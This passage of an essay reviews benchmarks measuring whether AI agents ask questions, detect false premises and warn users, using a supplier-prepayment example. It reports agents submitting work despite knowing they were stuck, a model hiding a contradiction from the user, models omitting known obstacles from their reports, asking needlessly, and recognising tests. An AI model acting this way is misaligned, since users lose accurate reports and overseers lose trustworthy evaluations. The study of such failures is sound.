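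The researchers then let five models question a simulated user, another language model that had the full request and answered only questions about the deleted parts. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all of the full requests. It completed 47% of the incomplete ones without asking and 78% when it could ask. These scores count a task as done if any of three attempts succeeded, which is lenient for a case like the prepayment, where the agent can't retry after sending the $100,000.

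GPT-5.2 asked the user questions most often, in 97% of its attempts at the tool-use tasks and 81% of its attempts at code repair, compared with 50% and 0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Another language model graded the attempts that contained questions. It judged that GPT-5.2 had asked needlessly in 38% of its graded attempts, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also judged that Gemini 3 Flash had asked too few questions in 31%, Gemini 3 Pro in 27%, and even GPT-5.2 in 21%. The figures for asking too few are probably low, because they exclude attempts in which the agent asked nothing.

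Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a detail with vague wording instead of deleting it. This could be harder for the agents, which often confidently assumed they knew which file a phrase like "the file" meant. A false premise may be even harder to spot, because the request looks complete and precise.

### Problems that appear during the work

The purchasing agent finds the court filings only after it has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests discoveries of this kind. Its 300 tasks, half database questions and half software repairs, contain 1,131 "blockers", points where the agent can't get the right answer without asking a person. About 42% of the blockers are missing details and 36% are ambiguous requests. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about schools in northern California that names schools in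 southern California.

The benchmark uses a version of the F1 score from Matsnev's tests, so it penalizes both needless questions and missed ones. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers the agent asks about. The score combines them:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its F1 score is 14.5%.

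In each pair of results below, the first figure is for database questions and the second is for software. The agents had three attempts at each task, as in LHAW.

| Model | Tasks passed with full information | Tasks passed when the agent had to ask | Blockers found | Questions that concerned a blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
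| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |

An agent fails a task unless it resolves every blocker, so the fall in tasks passed overstates how badly agents judge any single problem. An agent that caught each blocker 80% of the time would pass a task with four blockers only 41% of the time. The share of blockers found is therefore the more useful figure, but it is also low, as GPT-5.4 missed about three-quarters of them.

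The scoring would also penalize an agent for raising a sensible concern that the designers hadn't thought of. If a question doesn't match one of the planted blockers, the simulated human replies "irrelevant question" and the agent's precision falls.

Trinh and colleagues examined more than 3,600 failures and found that the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often. In 45% of its failures in one category, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted the work anyway. Similarly, an agent might recognize the danger in the court filings and still make the payment.

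Training can improve this. The researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each question about a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They added a final reward for the share of blockers it found. Without that final reward, a question would be worth asking if it had more than a one-in-four chance of hitting a blocker. The model got better at asking and completed more tasks. Training on either database questions or software tasks also helped with the other. This resembles the earlier suggestion of scoring warnings separately from finished work, although here every blocker earns the same reward regardless of how much money is at stake.

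### How quickly an answer loses its value

To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues prevented agents from asking questions and gave them the missing detail at a fixed point. They tested four models on 84 of the LHAW tasks, with more than 6,000 runs in total. The detail arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps that a fully informed agent would need. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

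| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

The first row gives the figures for the finding above that clarifying the goal soon loses its value. Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that an agent does worse if it gets an answer after the midpoint than if it never asks, but in their code-repair results even an answer 90% of the way through helped. Each row rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, and in code repair the agents sometimes did better with a slightly late answer than with the full request, probably by chance.

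A warning about the filings would be about equally useful at any time before the prepayment is sent, and much less useful afterward. In these experiments, by contrast, a late answer mainly wastes work. On the office tasks, for example, about 22% of the steps agents took before an answer at the 90% point were steps a fully informed agent didn't take.

In a separate study of 300 sessions on office tasks, agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Although GPT-5.2 asked in more sessions than Claude, it completed only 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude.

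LHAW tested the same three models on tasks from the same office benchmark and found much higher asking rates: 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. The selection of tasks differed, and other details of the setup may have too. A firm therefore can't expect its own agent to match a published asking rate.

### Premises that are false

The contradictions in HiL-Bench resemble a failed premise more than missing details do, but an agent can often find them by reading the request carefully. HiL-Bench tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of the database tasks, without access to the database. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%, with the smallest drop for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the text. The buyer's instruction conflicts with a fact in a court record rather than with itself, so the agent has to find that fact and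 then connect it to the payment.

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) examines whether models identify errors in a question and explain them to the user. One example is an arithmetic problem in which Maria uses "1/4 of a skein" and "182 yards", which contradict each other. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, identified the conflict and went over it repeatedly. It then chose an interpretation and answered without mentioning the conflict, which the paper describes as "deciding on behalf of the user".

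One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it fits with the HiL-Bench results, where Claude tended to note that it was stuck and submit anyway. The example also affects how researchers should measure warnings, because a test that searched the model's reasoning for signs of doubt would give DeepSeek-R1 credit, even though a user who read only the answer would not have learned of the doubt.

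The benchmark *RPCBench* (September 2026) grades the final response to requests for recommendations and includes newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It separates missing details from other faults, with 1,300 underspecified premises, 1,867 inconsistent ones and 1,020 unsupported ones. An inconsistent request might contradict what the model can see about the user. An unsupported one might depend on future events or on a kind of information that the database doesn't hold.

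This last kind is the closest to the prepayment case, because the supplier's survival is a future event. In *RPCBench*, however, the model can't look beyond the data it is given, and a good response is to tell the user that the premise can't be verified. The purchasing agent has evidence that the premise is doubtful, so it can also give the buyer a rough probability.

### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

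The earlier discussion of incentives raised the possibility that training on finished tasks produces agents that keep quiet about problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), which covers its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, includes a relevant test called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's safety overview, both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the overview point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

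These omissions are worrying because a known obstacle should be easy to report. The agent has run into it, and the user will probably want to know how it affected the work. The court filings, by contrast, don't stop the purchasing agent from doing anything, so it can send the money, truthfully report that it did, and leave the filings out. But the results don't show why the models omitted the obstacles, so they aren't direct evidence that rewarding finished tasks caused the omissions.

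Firms may be able to reduce such omissions by telling their agents to report anything they find that bears on whether a payment should go ahead. A buyer who has never thought of insolvency can't ask for a warning about it, but this instruction would cover it. Whether agents would follow such a general instruction reliably is an open question.

Good results on such tests warrant some caution. In the same overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so interprets similar scores as a sign of decline. A firm that checked its agent with an obviously invented supplier might see more candor than it would get in ordinary use.

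### Whether agents foresee more than their principals

None of these experiments shows that an agent foresees more than the person it works for, because the researchers planted the problems themselves and compared models with one another. The test in which Claude lost access to the database suggests that an agent's advantage might come from examining the data. Claude found many more problems that way than the few it found by thinking about the request. Similarly, the purchasing agent learned of the supplier's troubles from filings that a buyer could also have read in a morning.

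Contests that compare AI systems with human forecasters don't settle the matter, because the organizers normally supply the questions. Contestants only have to estimate the chance of an event that someone else has already thought of. The buyer's difficulty comes earlier, since the possibility of insolvency never came up. Someone could be excellent at forecasting a supplier's solvency when asked and still never think to raise the question.

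The same limitation applies to the experiment described earlier, in which AI models predicted missing contract terms better than practicing lawyers did. Arbel and Hoffman chose which term to remove, and so told everyone where the gap was.

A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same instruction and files, and ask each to list what could go wrong. An agent might win by reading more in the time allowed. That would still count as greater foresight in the prepayment case, because a buyer who delegates a task usually doesn't intend to read the files. But the buyer may also know things that aren't in any file, such as a promise from the supplier's parent company, and a comparison based only on documents would miss them.

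### Whether people would heed a warning

The simulated users in LHAW and HiL-Bench read every question, answer it at once and never get annoyed. Real people are less patient and tend to stop reading after too many warnings, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Interruptions also disrupt people who do pay attention. Gulati and colleagues cite two older experiments, one showing that how well people do a task depends on when they are interrupted, and the other measuring how hard it is for them to recover from a badly timed interruption.

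The benchmarks probably understate the share of an agent's warnings that would be false in practice. Every task in HiL-Bench contains at least three blockers, while most payments have nothing seriously wrong. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 payments, ten of which the buyer would cancel if fully informed. An agent that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others will send about 58 warnings, of which only eight (14%) matter. The same agent would look much more precise in a test where half the payments were bad.

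Agents can adjust how often they ask questions to suit the user's availability. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user and ran 300 attempts with each. It asked 266 questions when told the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, 241 when told the user was doing other work but available, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. Questions raised the agent's average progress on the tasks by 17 percentage points with the executive and 26 with the waiting user.

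The agent also asked most often when it most needed an answer. It averaged 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing detail was essential and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 when it could guess the detail and the user was the executive. This result is a good sign, although it covers only details that the user already knew.

The wording of the executive's description could cause trouble in the prepayment case. Under that description, the agent was to interrupt only if going ahead would "lead to a factual failure", and otherwise to make a reasonable assumption about minor details. Paying a supplier that may become insolvent isn't a factual failure, because the name, amount and account would all be right. The agent might therefore follow the instruction carefully and never mention the filings. A firm that wants fewer interruptions would do better to base its threshold on possible losses.

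### Testing for an overlooked contingency

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents warn users, unprompted, about a contingency the user has demonstrably overlooked. A test would need a complete request, evidence against its premise somewhere in the agent's files, and a user who hadn't thought of the problem. It would record what the agent told the user before taking a step it couldn't undo, and whether the user then made a different decision.

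The researchers would also need requests with sound premises, to count false alarms, and users who knew about the risk and had accepted it. Otherwise an agent could do well by objecting to everything. Comparing users who had accepted the risk with users who had overlooked it would show whether agents can tell them apart, which none of these benchmarks tries to test.

The hardest part would be establishing what the buyer had overlooked. Asking directly about insolvency would alert the buyer to it, and asking for a list of everything that might go wrong with the purchase might do the same. Researchers could instead divide the buyers at random, have one group make the list, and let only the other group work with the agent. If hardly anyone in the first group mentioned insolvency, the researchers could assume that most of the second group had missed it too, though they wouldn't know which buyers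 had.
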